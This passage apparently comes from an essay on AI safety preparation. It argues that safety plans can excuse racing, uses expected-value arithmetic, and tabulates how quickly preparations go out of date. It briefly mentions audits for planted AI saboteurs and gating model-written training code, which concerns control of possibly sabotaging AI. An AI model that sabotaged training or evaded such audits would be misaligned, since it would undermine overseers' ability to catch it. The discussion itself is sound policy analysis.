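Preparation could also increase the danger by making a race look responsible. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* argues that companies that plan to have AI solve alignment are admitting they don't expect to solve it themselves. It adds that they are relying on an untried method for a problem of unknown difficulty, and treating this as good enough to keep building. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* suggests that the plan's main effect may be to give developers "a story to tell to worried people".

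AI companies were already racing before they had detailed safety plans, so most would probably continue without them. But a reassuring plan could influence a government that is deciding whether to act. Suppose the plan has a 10% chance of leading officials to drop a law that would have lowered the risk by 12 points. The expected harm is 1.2 points, which cancels the whole benefit in the original example. Nobody has measured how often safety plans have this effect.

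A company can make its plan harder to use as an excuse by publishing which preparations aren't ready and what it won't do until they are. For example, it could say that its auditors missed two of five planted saboteurs and that no new model will write training code until they find all five. Safety work can also strengthen the case for slowing down. One commenter on the same post suggests using automated alignment research to produce alarming demonstrations that would make a pause more convincing.

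### How quickly preparation goes out of date

Preparation that helps in only one scenario depends on details of the technology, so it tends to go out of date sooner than preparation that helps in almost any AI emergency. The times below are rough guesses at how long each item takes to lose half its value if nobody updates it.

| Preparation | Where it helps | Time to lose half its value |
|---|---|---|
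| Authority to stop a training run, with named deputies | Almost any AI emergency | 3 years, or until the next reorganisation |
| Contacts at other companies and agencies | Almost any AI emergency | 1 year |
| Reservists trained on a company's tools | Emergencies at that company | 6 months |
| Computing limits in a draft treaty | An international halt | 1 year |
| Tests built around one model's weaknesses | That model and close relatives | 3 months |
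| A forecast of when AI will replace researchers | Plans tied to that date | 3 months |

The AI Futures Project's August forecast, for instance, was badly out of date by November. If an item loses half its value every *h* months, the share left after *t* months is:

share left = (1/2)^(t/h)

After a year, tests with a three-month half-life keep about 6% of their value, while a rule with a three-year half-life keeps 79%.

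The better choice therefore depends on how soon people will need it. Suppose a rule about stopping training runs would lower the risk by 1 point in 80% of scenarios, and a set of specialised tests would lower it by 10 points in 20% of them. At first, the tests would lower the risk by an average of 2 points and the rule by 0.8. If the emergency comes after two months, the tests are still ahead, by about 1.3 points to 0.8. The two are equal after a little more than four months, and after a year the rule is ahead by about 0.6 points to 0.1.

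The case for general preparation was stronger in 2024, when many people expected the crunch period to be years away, than it is in December 2026, when the period may already have begun. Regular updates also help, because a team that revises its tests for every new model doesn't have to guess when it will need them.
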